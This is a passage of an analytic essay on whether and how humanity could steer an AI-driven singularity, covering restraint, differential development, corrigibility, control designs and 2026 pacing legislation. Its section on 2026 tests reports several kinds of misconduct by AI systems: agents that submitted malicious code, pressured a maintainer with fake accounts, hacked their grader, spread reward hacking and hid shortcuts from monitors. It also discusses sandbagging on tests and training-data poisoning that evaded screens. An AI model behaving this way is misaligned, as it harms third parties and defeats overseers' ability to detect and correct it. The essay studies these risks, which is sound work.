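In the 20% case, believing that a race is inevitable helps to cause one. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, illustrates such self-fulfilling beliefs with a bank run. Customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money, and the bank then fails even if it was sound. Jedlička also cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares an invention to an open door that people can choose not to walk through. Vinge could accept the comparison but reply that somebody will always walk through the door if enough people are near it.

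Nick Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture" is a more general version of the inevitability claim. The conjecture is that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* gives the example of Charles Babbage, who envisioned a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s. Engineers had built most of it by 1991.

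The example supports the conjecture, but also shows that the conjecture implies little about timing. Sandberg notes that craftsmen of Babbage's day could probably have made the parts precisely enough. The machine was therefore feasible, yet nobody built it for more than a century and a half, though no law prohibited it. If superintelligence were delayed for a similar time, no one alive today would live to see it.

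### When people have held back

The most famous case of voluntary restraint comes from biology. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines the next year and later relaxed them as the fears faded.

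At Asilomar, as with AI, experts raised the alarm before any disaster. But the field was small, many of its laboratories depended on public grants, and hardly anyone was making money from it yet. The scientists also gave up only a few months of work. Asilomar is good evidence that researchers can agree to delay a technology and shape its use, but weak evidence that they would permanently give up something valuable.

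Restraint has been less complete for germline editing, which changes DNA that future generations inherit. Many countries forbid its use in reproduction, but in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. A court sent him to prison, and the practice did not become common. Most people would still call the restriction fairly successful. A similar restriction on AI might fail after a single breach, however, if one developer could start an intelligence explosion.

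The same difference limits what we can learn from nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them during the 1970s, yet only nine have them today. Countries have held back from a weapon with obvious military value, which is strong evidence that competition does not always prevent restraint. But this restraint limited the bomb's spread without stopping the first country from building it.

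Sandberg collects many other attempts at restraint, including these:

| Technology | Attempt | Result | Comparison with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Most countries banned it after the birth of Dolly the sheep | Successful so far | Few people want to clone anyone, but demand for AI is enormous |
| Military weather control | A 1977 convention | Successful so far | It never worked reliably, while AI already does much useful work |
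| Blinding laser weapons | A UN protocol, in force since 1998 | Largely successful, though armies have developed dazzling weapons | Armies can do without one type of weapon more easily than without AI |
| Embryonic stem cells | A 1996 US ban on federal funding for research that harms embryos | Private and state money kept the field going | Companies already pay for most leading AI research |
| Strong encryption | US export controls in the 1990s | Failed, because people could easily copy the code | People can also copy a trained AI model |

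Several of the successes involved technologies that few people wanted or that hardly worked, so they are weak tests of the competition premise. Sandberg concludes that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties are involved.

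AI meets only the condition about facilities, because training a leading model takes vast data centres full of advanced chips. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, points out that one company, ASML, has a near-monopoly on the machines that print the patterns on such chips, and that the United States has used this to restrict sales to China. But he observes that small teams with limited resources can often outperform a leading AI system a few years after its release. A ban that relied on the size of data centres would therefore get harder to enforce each year, so delay is a more realistic aim than prevention.

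The number of developers matters too, even if all of them mean well. Sandberg describes the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when one actor can bring about a result that affects everyone. Suppose each of *n* developers has an independent chance *p* of wrongly concluding that a dangerous project is safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 5%, the chance is 5% with one developer, 40% with ten and 92% with fifty. Developers who share information and check one another's judgement can lower these figures.

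Nielsen thinks Bostrom's early writing dismissed bans too quickly. A ban can be useful even if it doesn't stop everyone, just as a lock is useful even though it won't stop a determined burglar. Nielsen suggests that opposition to nuclear power made some potentially very profitable nuclear technologies so expensive to develop that companies never explored them. If so, public opinion and regulation can reduce the competitive advantage that Vinge's argument relies on.

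### Aiming without foresight

Even if people had time to choose, they would still need to know which choice to make. The event-horizon school holds that nobody can predict what happens after superintelligence arrives. If so, it is unclear how anyone could aim for a good result.

The physicist James Clerk Maxwell considered a similar problem in his 1873 *Essay for the Eranus Club on Science and Free Will*. He called a system stable if a tiny change now makes only a tiny difference later, and unstable if it can make a large difference within a finite time. His examples of such "singular points" include a rock balanced on a mountainside, a spark that sets a forest alight and a "little word which sets the world a fighting". The energy released is out of proportion to whatever triggers it. Someone on a watershed may go down into either of two valleys because of a deviation too small to notice.

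Nobody with imperfect knowledge can predict what will happen at such a point. Yet Maxwell thought that all great human achievements depend on using these points when they occur. Vinge similarly qualified his claim that the singularity is inevitable. He added that humans initiate it and can set the initial conditions, since small things trigger even the largest avalanche, but he admitted that the right nudge might not be clear.

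A ball on a ridge shows how much foresight steering needs. Suppose the ball lies within 1 mm of the top, on either side, with every position equally likely. Moving it 0.1 mm to the left raises the chance that it rolls into the left-hand valley only from 50% to 55%. Moving it 2 mm to the left makes that certain. A person can therefore steer the ball without being able to predict where in the valley it will stop, but they have to know which valley is better and move the ball further than their uncertainty about where it started.

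Maxwell gave a practical example of the same point using gun-cotton, an explosive. Chemists mainly looked for a kind that had never exploded under given conditions, even with small irregularities in manufacture and storage, rather than trying to predict when a batch would go off by itself. This allowed them to rule out a class of bad outcomes without forecasting any particular one.

Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, which connects Maxwell's essay with AI, describes a hypothetical nuclear bomb triggered by random radioactive decay. Everyone can predict that the explosion will be devastating, even though nobody can predict when it will happen. Chalmers makes a comparable prediction about superintelligence. He would not expect humans to survive in the long run if a system valued scientific progress but was indifferent to human existence, whatever the system discovered.

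These examples count against the claim that steering is impossible without detailed foresight, but they make steering a singularity look easier than it would be. People know what nuclear bombs do because they have seen them explode, and chemists could test one sample after another. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, and a serious mistake with the first one might leave no chance to try again. A system's goals might also change as it redesigned itself, so one that looked safe at the start could still lead to the wrong valley.

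### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

The main theory of how to choose a route is differential technological development, which Bostrom named in 2002. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. On this theory, people may eventually develop every powerful technology, but they can try to change the order in which they do so.

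Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 10 years and protection against it in 18. If the chance of disaster is 3% a year while the world is unprotected, the total risk over the eight-year gap is about 22%. Bringing the protection forward by five years cuts the risk to about 9%. Delaying the dangerous technology by five years would do the same, and neither measure requires a permanent ban.

Sandberg describes three ways of making a risky technology less harmful. Engineers can modify the technology itself, for example by capturing a power station's carbon emissions. They can add a defence, such as seat belts in cars. Or they can develop a substitute, such as solar power in place of coal. No one yet has a quantum computer powerful enough to break current codes, but cryptographers are already applying this approach by designing codes that quantum computers cannot break.

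The order of inventions can have enormous consequences. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If they had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that Europeans brought to the Americas.

Speeding up a technology is also politically easier than banning one, partly because it needs less agreement. One willing funder out of ten may be enough for protective research, just as one holdout may be enough to break a ban. Early support can have lasting effects too. The price of solar modules has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped, so ten doublings reduce it to about a ninth of its starting level.

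Nielsen's main objection is that people often can't agree on which technologies are protective. A country with a shield against nuclear missiles may feel safer about striking first, even though the shield looks purely defensive. Some people tell him that brain–computer interfaces are obviously protective because they would help humans keep up with AI, while others consider them obviously dangerous because a company or government could use them to control people. In 2002 Bostrom himself listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, arguing that it would help with other dangers such as self-replicating nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would list it today.

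Experts can also miss a danger completely. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers used a translation of it to develop the stealth bomber.

Von Neumann raised a deeper doubt in a 1955 essay, quoted in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024). He wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the ...". He expected no general solution and put his hope in "a long sequence of small, correct decisions".

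Even a clearly protective invention helps only if people use it. In the 1960s the United States developed electronic locks to prevent anyone from firing nuclear weapons without authorisation. According to Sandberg, the armed forces resented the locks and were slow to install them, and may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

The strategy works best when a protective technology acts directly on a known danger, as new codes do. Sandberg thinks it less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, which have many indirect effects. This seriously limits its use in choosing a route to the singularity, because both AI and human enhancement raise the general ability to invent things, including dangerous ones. Chalmers saw a case for encouraging brain emulation and enhancement but thought it unrealistic to deter all other AI research.

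### Losing control without a decision

All these strategies assume that somebody can identify a technology or a decision that matters. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control even if nobody makes such a decision, AI's abilities never jump suddenly and no machine seeks power.

Their argument starts with why economies, governments and cultures broadly serve people. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but the systems also depend on people to function. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments depend on taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and officials can refuse to carry out orders. If AI did most of this work better and more cheaply, institutions could prosper without most people, who would lose much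 of their power to object.

Each step could be reasonable for whoever took it. Suppose having people review an AI's decisions adds 6% to a company's costs, while competitors that skip these reviews charge 5% more than their costs. The company has to charge more than they do, lose money or stop the reviews. Governments would face similar pressure from rival states. Making every AI system do exactly what its user asks would not solve the problem.

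Kulveit and colleagues argue that using governments to correct the economy could shift the problem from the economy to the state. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on a state that no longer needed their work or taxes. Some governments that rely on oil revenue already give their citizens little attention. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

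People might remain rich for a long time under such an arrangement. The outcome would then be human-centred in terms of welfare but not control. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until many could not afford necessities.

Jedlička replies that this account leaves out much of how societies behave. It describes feedback that makes the problem worse but hardly any that would limit it. People interpret events, organise and fight back. American screenwriters, for example, went on strike in 2023 partly to restrict studios' use of AI. Countries also differ in how they can respond. The European Union's tradition of protecting workers may help it absorb the shock, and China's government can keep tight control of how companies use AI. Jedlička expects that the approach of very powerful AI could cause an abrupt social break, a "social singularity", before the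 technology arrives.

This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose control smoothly, but conflict does not guarantee that they would keep it. The English workers who broke machines in 1811–12 and the early 1830s had little lasting effect. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI-run surveillance and policing could stop protest before it became effective. A strike also works only while employers need the strikers, so resistance is most likely to succeed early.

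The claim about competition is open to the same doubts as Vinge's. Rich countries have paid for pensions, safety rules and limits on pollution for generations, and their economies have survived competition from countries that have not. But the rich countries still benefited from a healthy and educated workforce.

Steering may still be possible without a single decisive moment. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and developing AI delegates that represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more such limits cost, the harder companies and countries will try to evade them. Von Neumann's sequence of small decisions suits this problem better than a single ban or treaty would, but the decisions may get harder to make over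 time. For example, a legislature can easily require human judges while nearly all judges are human, but might struggle to bring them back after decades of relying on machines.

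## Proposals for steering an AI-driven singularity

Proposals for steering an AI-driven singularity focus on the goals that developers give AI systems, the kinds of system they build, how fast AI improves AI, and who has the legal power to stop a developer. Success in one area doesn't guarantee success in the others. For example, a single company could still control a machine with excellent goals, and a strict law could delay a machine without improving its goals.

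### Giving machines the right goals

Yudkowsky used the name "Friendly AI" for a machine that benefits people and continues to do so as it rewrites itself. The idea relies on the machine preserving its own goals. Parents who love their children would refuse a pill that made them stop caring, because by their present standards the result would be terrible. A machine that judged every change to its design by its present goals would likewise reject changes to those goals. Developers would therefore have to get the goals right only once, before the machine became too powerful to correct.

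The same mechanism would also preserve mistakes. A machine built by mistake to make people report being happy would resist correction as firmly as one built to make them happy. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition" as an alternative to writing down a fixed list of values. The machine would act on the wishes people would share if they knew more and thought more clearly, but nobody knows how to work out what those wishes would be.

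Other researchers have tried to design machines that accept correction. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a machine that is unsure what people want can have a reason to let them switch it off. Suppose it estimates that a plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to people and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of +2. If the machine first consults someone who always judges plans correctly, that person will stop the plan if it is bad, making the outcome 0 instead of −10, and the expected value rises to +6.

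People also make mistakes. If the person misjudges a share *e* of plans, good or bad, the expected value of consulting them is

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

If a machine is 60% sure that a plan is good, consulting a person is better than acting alone as long as the person is wrong less than 40% of the time. If the machine is 95% sure, the person has to be wrong less than 5% of the time. A machine that became much better than people at judging plans would therefore have less and less reason to consult them. Developers could train it to accept correction even when it thought the person was mistaken, but its obedience would then depend entirely on the training.

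Developers mostly shape today's models by training them to produce answers that people or other AI systems rate highly. Anthropic also gives its models a written "constitution" of principles. With these methods, nobody has to define kindness or honesty mathematically, a problem that troubled early work on Friendly AI, because models learn such concepts from human writing. But a model can get a high rating by seeming honest, so it may learn to seem honest rather than to be honest.

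### Whose values?

The people writing AI constitutions have so far mostly been employees of AI companies. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Saffron Huang and colleagues asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the resulting principles. This is more democratic than leaving the choice to a company, but Americans are a small part of humanity, and the researchers still had to decide how to turn the votes into principles.

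Voting can also fail to produce a consistent answer. Suppose three equally large groups rank liberty, equality and security in these orders:

- liberty, equality, security;
- equality, security, liberty;
- security, liberty, equality.

If two-thirds of people put liberty above equality, two-thirds put equality above security, and two-thirds put security above liberty, a machine told to follow the majority would have no top priority.

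One proposal does not require people to agree on everything. Nearly everyone would want a superintelligence to leave humans alive and able to change their minds, so developers could aim for that minimum and leave other questions to parliaments, courts and families. This leaves less to agree on, but a machine powerful enough to guarantee the minimum would still have to decide some disputed cases, such as whether a group of humans may build a rival machine.

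### What tests found in 2026

The values developers choose matter only if models act on them. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with its safeguards against hacking turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), no harm resulted.

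When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less often. The model could evidently state the right value without acting on it, since it often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much their values had improved.

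In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei (2026), treats an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a warning to the whole industry. A swarm of agents attacked targets they had not been asked to attack and tried to hack into the program that was grading them. Anthropic is OpenAI's main competitor, but Amodei acknowledges that it has had similar, less severe incidents.

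Groups of agents may behave worse than their members do alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated by themselves, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Testing one agent at a time could therefore give developers too much confidence in a large team of AI agents doing research.

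Training against bad behaviour can also hide it. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) compares how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, cheated in 0.8% of runs, and the worst, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 62.8%. This gap suggests that developers can greatly reduce cheating. But a rate of 0.8% would still mean about 80 cheats in 10,000 similar tasks, and a single act of sabotage might corrupt the next generation of AI.

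### Keeping AI as a tool

Developers who cannot be sure of a machine's goals could limit what it does, so that its goals matter less. An advisory system, sometimes called an oracle, only answers questions. A narrow system does one job, such as designing proteins. Confinement would go further by cutting a system off from the outside world, though Vinge thought this impractical because a confined machine must still communicate with people to be useful.

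In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the engineer Eric Drexler argued that narrow systems could produce an intelligence explosion without a single agent that transforms itself. Separate services could design, train and test new models, and none would need long-term goals. People could have superhuman help with almost any task without creating a superhuman agent.

The main difficulty is that customers want agents. Giving one instruction to a system that plans and finishes a whole project is easier than coordinating twenty services, and AI companies now compete to sell such agents. A set of services could also behave like an agent if somebody wrote a program to pass work between them.

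Even a system that obeyed its rules perfectly might not survive competition. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge expected a rule-bound superhuman servant to lose to more capable "unfettered versions". He called the idea of such a servant "a wonderful one" and imagined one a thousand times as capable as its owner, which could grant every safe wish and have 99.9% of its time left over.

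The handicap from restricting AI systems matters more if it compounds. Suppose unrestricted systems double in ability every 12 months by helping to design their successors, while restricted ones take 15 months because people check each step. If both start at the same level, the unrestricted systems will be twice as capable as the restricted ones after five years and four times as capable after ten.

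If a safe system were always 10% less capable than an unsafe one, many customers would accept the difference. A bank, for example, has good reason to prefer an agent it can stop over a slightly more capable one that might empty its accounts. Vinge's objection is most convincing when AI developers use the systems for their own research, because the capability gap then compounds and no outside customer can insist on safety.

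### Rules written by AI and approved by people

In *A Soft Landing into the Singularity* (2025), the philosopher Luca Rivelli proposes using advanced AI to design rules instead of letting it govern. He sees a paradox in some visions of the singularity. Hospitals, airlines and nuclear power stations make people follow checklists because human judgement is unreliable, yet these visions would give control of society to language models, which choose each word partly at random and sometimes invent facts.

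Rivelli's alternative, which he calls mediated control, has three stages:

1. A highly capable language model designs an algorithm, a set of exact rules for doing something such as allocating electricity.
2. People test the algorithm and decide whether to adopt it, ideally through an elected body or a referendum.
3. An ordinary computer runs the algorithm. Where full automation isn't practical, human staff follow it as a strict procedure.

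The AI would also have to write its program in separate modules, with comments that explain what each module does and why. Modules make checking much easier. Suppose a program has 60 yes-or-no settings. At a million tests per second, trying every combination would take more than 36,000 years. If the program instead consists of three independent modules with 20 settings each, testing them separately would take about three seconds. This works only if the modules do not affect one another in unexpected ways, so engineers would also have to test how they work together.

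Rivelli considers whether people could trust programs written by an unreliable or deceptive AI. He recommends mathematical proofs for the most critical parts, repeated human review, and monitoring once the program is in use. He would also train the AI mainly on science and engineering, so that it learned less about manipulating people. He admits that none of this guarantees safety against a sufficiently capable and determined AI.

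Proofs have become a more practical safeguard since Rivelli wrote, because AI can now produce long computer-checked proofs. But a proof shows only that a program meets its specification. If the specification is to minimise average waiting time in hospitals, a verified program might still neglect the few patients whose treatment takes longest.

Review can fail too. Balcells Obeso and colleagues told Claude to write training data that would make a small model misaligned while passing a safety screen, and it succeeded when given enough attempts (*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, 2026). Engineers can tell what each line of a program does by reading it, which isn't true of training data, but an AI that could practise against the reviewers might also learn what they tend to miss.

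Rivelli puts much of the emphasis on ordinary algorithms being deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same input. Being able to inspect them matters more. A language model that always chose the most likely next word would be nearly deterministic, but its reasoning would be no easier to follow. Rivelli also acknowledges that some simple deterministic programs behave in ways nobody can predict without running them.

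Rivelli also raises the objection that fixed rules may be too rigid for problems such as climate change or managing the world economy. Officials could ask the AI for new rules whenever conditions changed, but if the rules changed every day, officials would have little time to examine them and their approval would become a formality. Mediated control therefore suits railway signalling much better than a financial crisis.

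### Refusing to build some machines

In 2025 the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, called on governments to prevent the development of AI that is autonomous, general and more intelligent than people, which he considers the most dangerous kind. A system that lacked one of these properties, such as a superhuman protein designer that cannot set its own tasks, could remain legal. Governments would limit how much computing power developers could use and make them liable for harm caused by systems with all three properties.

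Aguirre points out that governments already restrict nuclear weapons, space weapons and the genetic engineering of humans. His proposal doesn't require solving the problem of machine values first, and it would leave many of AI's benefits available.

However, a limit on computing power weakens as software improves. The best guess in the Epoch AI newsletter's essay is that the computing power needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year. At that rate, developers who obey a fixed limit could after three years build a system that would have needed 1,000 times the limit at the start. If the computing power needed only halves each year, the figure is 8 times. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would have to supervise more and more computers, including those of universities and ordinary businesses.

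According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft code Microsoft published in September would leave capable machines in use but rank human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The company's models would have to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than get around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

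With a clear ranking of principles, engineers know what to train and test for. But the UK AI Security Institute's experiment shows that a model can recognise a principle and still break it, so writing the code is easier than getting a model to follow it. The code also protects whoever has the authority to give instructions, so a model that obeyed a dictator would satisfy the ranking.

### Slowing down self-improvement

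Better values and safer designs take time to develop. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

Amodei took up the idea of a slowdown in September. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. By 2026 he considered the models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on one Saturday.

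In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and control over the overall pace of frontier AI. He recommended waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous training or releases.

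A compulsory wait would set a minimum generation time. According to Ord's analysis, this would rule out a finite-time singularity but not very fast growth. The table shows the most improvement possible in a year if everything except the wait took no time.

| Wait | Most generations in a year | If each improves by 10% | If each doubles in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 12 times | 67 million times |
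| 60 days | 6 | 1.8 times | 64 times |
| 90 days | 4 | 1.5 times | 16 times |

In practice, training takes months, so a wait would matter little at first, but it would matter more as AI shortened the other steps. While they waited, developers could still use older models for research and improve the software around a model without calling the result a new one. A law would have to define which changes trigger the wait.

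Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, far shorter than the one Amodei recommends to others. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, takes this as a sign of the pressure on laboratories to balance safety against investors' demands. Amodei says the wait may get longer. Anthropic has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work.

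These measures put a company at a real disadvantage, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But they show how little one company is willing to do alone, and Amodei himself argues for a law on these grounds.

Ord lists several other limits that laws, industry standards or company policies could impose on recursive self-improvement:

- careful monitoring;
- keeping meaningful human control;
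- a limit on how much capability can increase each month;
- compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels of capability;
- bans on certain methods.

He gives three reasons for considering them. Recursive self-improvement could make AI advance faster than safety research and public debate. A single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all its successors. Bigger jumps between models would give society less chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful models.

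A wait is easier to measure than a monthly limit on capability, which sounds more precise but would require regulators to have an agreed scale for measuring capability. Compulsory pauses at particular capability levels need only a test for each level, although a model that recognised the test might deliberately do badly.

Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column, describes a memo in which OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, call for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Laboratories would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing the next threshold. They warn that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This is a notable concession from a company trying to build superintelligence, because it means that aligning AI's values may not be enough to keep it under control.

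Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. The futurist David Wood disagrees. In August 2025 he estimated a two-thirds chance that the world would pause its rush towards artificial general intelligence, while one of his readers estimated 1%. Wood argues that fear of nuclear winter helped change the minds of American and Soviet leaders in the 1980s, and that governments could begin with modest agreements between a few countries. He admits that his figures are guesses, but 1% seems too low given how many AI leaders asked for limits a year later.

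### Is pacing a form of regulatory capture?

AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, in which rules meant to protect the public end up protecting the companies they regulate.

The suspicion is reasonable, because an audit that costs $10 million takes 0.1% of revenue from a company that earns $10 billion but 10% from one that earns $100 million. People who favour regulation have similar worries. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants government to act without leaving the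 solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

The charge of self-interest fits some parts of the plan better than others. Lawmakers can exempt small companies from audits, and a compulsory wait would most restrict the company with the strongest new model, because companies that are behind have less to gain from using theirs. If Anthropic is in the lead, the wait would be a poor way to protect its position. Even a self-interested proposal may be good policy, provided public officials write the rules and decide when companies have met them.

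Sacks prefers product liability to official approval, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Under strict liability, victims of a defective product can claim damages without proving the company was careless. The European Union's new strict liability rules take effect on 9 December 2026. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said the fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

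Liability lets companies find the cheapest way to prevent ordinary accidents, and it needs no regulator to predict them. It works badly for catastrophes because the damage can exceed what a company is able to pay, and nobody could sue after human extinction. A company worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it, so it has too little incentive to prevent such an event.

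### What the laws and declarations could stop

In late September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

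*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, compares three stronger proposals that members of Congress have since put forward. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The table also includes the main state laws and an international declaration.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it could stop | Main gap |
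|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Proposed | A model that the government judges dangerous | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Proposed | The release of an advanced model without approval | Approval comes at release, after a company may have used the model internally |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Capabilities growing faster than the government allows | Most measures would start only after 18 months |
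| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Secrecy about safety plans and serious incidents | Relies mainly on disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The same, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Fines of at most $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Safety claims that no outsider has checked | Audits begin in 2028 |
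| Paris Call | Signed on 9 November 2026 | Nothing by legal force | No deadlines or common limits on risk |

A company could run an intelligence explosion inside its own data centres without releasing the model, so a rule that applies only at release would protect customers but might come too late to affect the explosion. The SAFE AI Act addresses this most directly, because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on the pace of improvement. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. But if a new generation of AI takes six months, three more could arrive before most of the act applied.

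State laws cannot slow AI down much by themselves, but they can give regulators and the public information needed for a stronger law. New York's law applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of what they take in each year. Bad publicity may deter them more than the fine.

The Paris Call is legally the weakest measure. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Call could not stop a race without the two countries that lead in AI, even if its promises were binding.

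### Which humans would be steering?

Most of these proposals aim to keep AI under human control, which in practice would mean control by a few executives, officials and evaluators, mainly in the United States. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, argues that the laboratories' decisions must serve the public interest. Without outside authority, the public depends on companies to decide what that interest is.

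dw2's *The Oligarch Control Problem* (2025), a post on Wood's blog, describes two successive losses of control. In an "economic singularity", AI does nearly all work better than people, and those who own it no longer need anyone else. In the technological singularity that follows, superintelligent machines make the important decisions, and the owners lose control as well. Solving the second problem without the first would leave most of humanity subject to a small group of people with perfectly obedient machines.

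Wood expects the owners, even if they are not wicked, to fear attack from one another and put their own security first, especially if further progress might give one of them a brief but decisive advantage. Several owners might instead keep each other in check, as rival companies and states sometimes do. That would offer some protection, but more to the owners than to everyone else, and only if none of them got far ahead.

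Letting governments decide which AI models to block would make those decisions more accountable in democracies, but it would also give those governments enormous power. A state that could block every dangerous model could also block its opponents' models and keep the most capable ones for its army or police. Courts, legislatures and independent evaluators would have to supervise the regulator as well as the companies.

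Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states while cooperating with them where each side can verify the other's promises. He welcomes the White House's recent steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could keep a misunderstanding from becoming a crisis, but it gives other countries no say in what either power builds. Even the strongest of the three American proposals would be accountable to a Congress elected by about 4% of the world's people.
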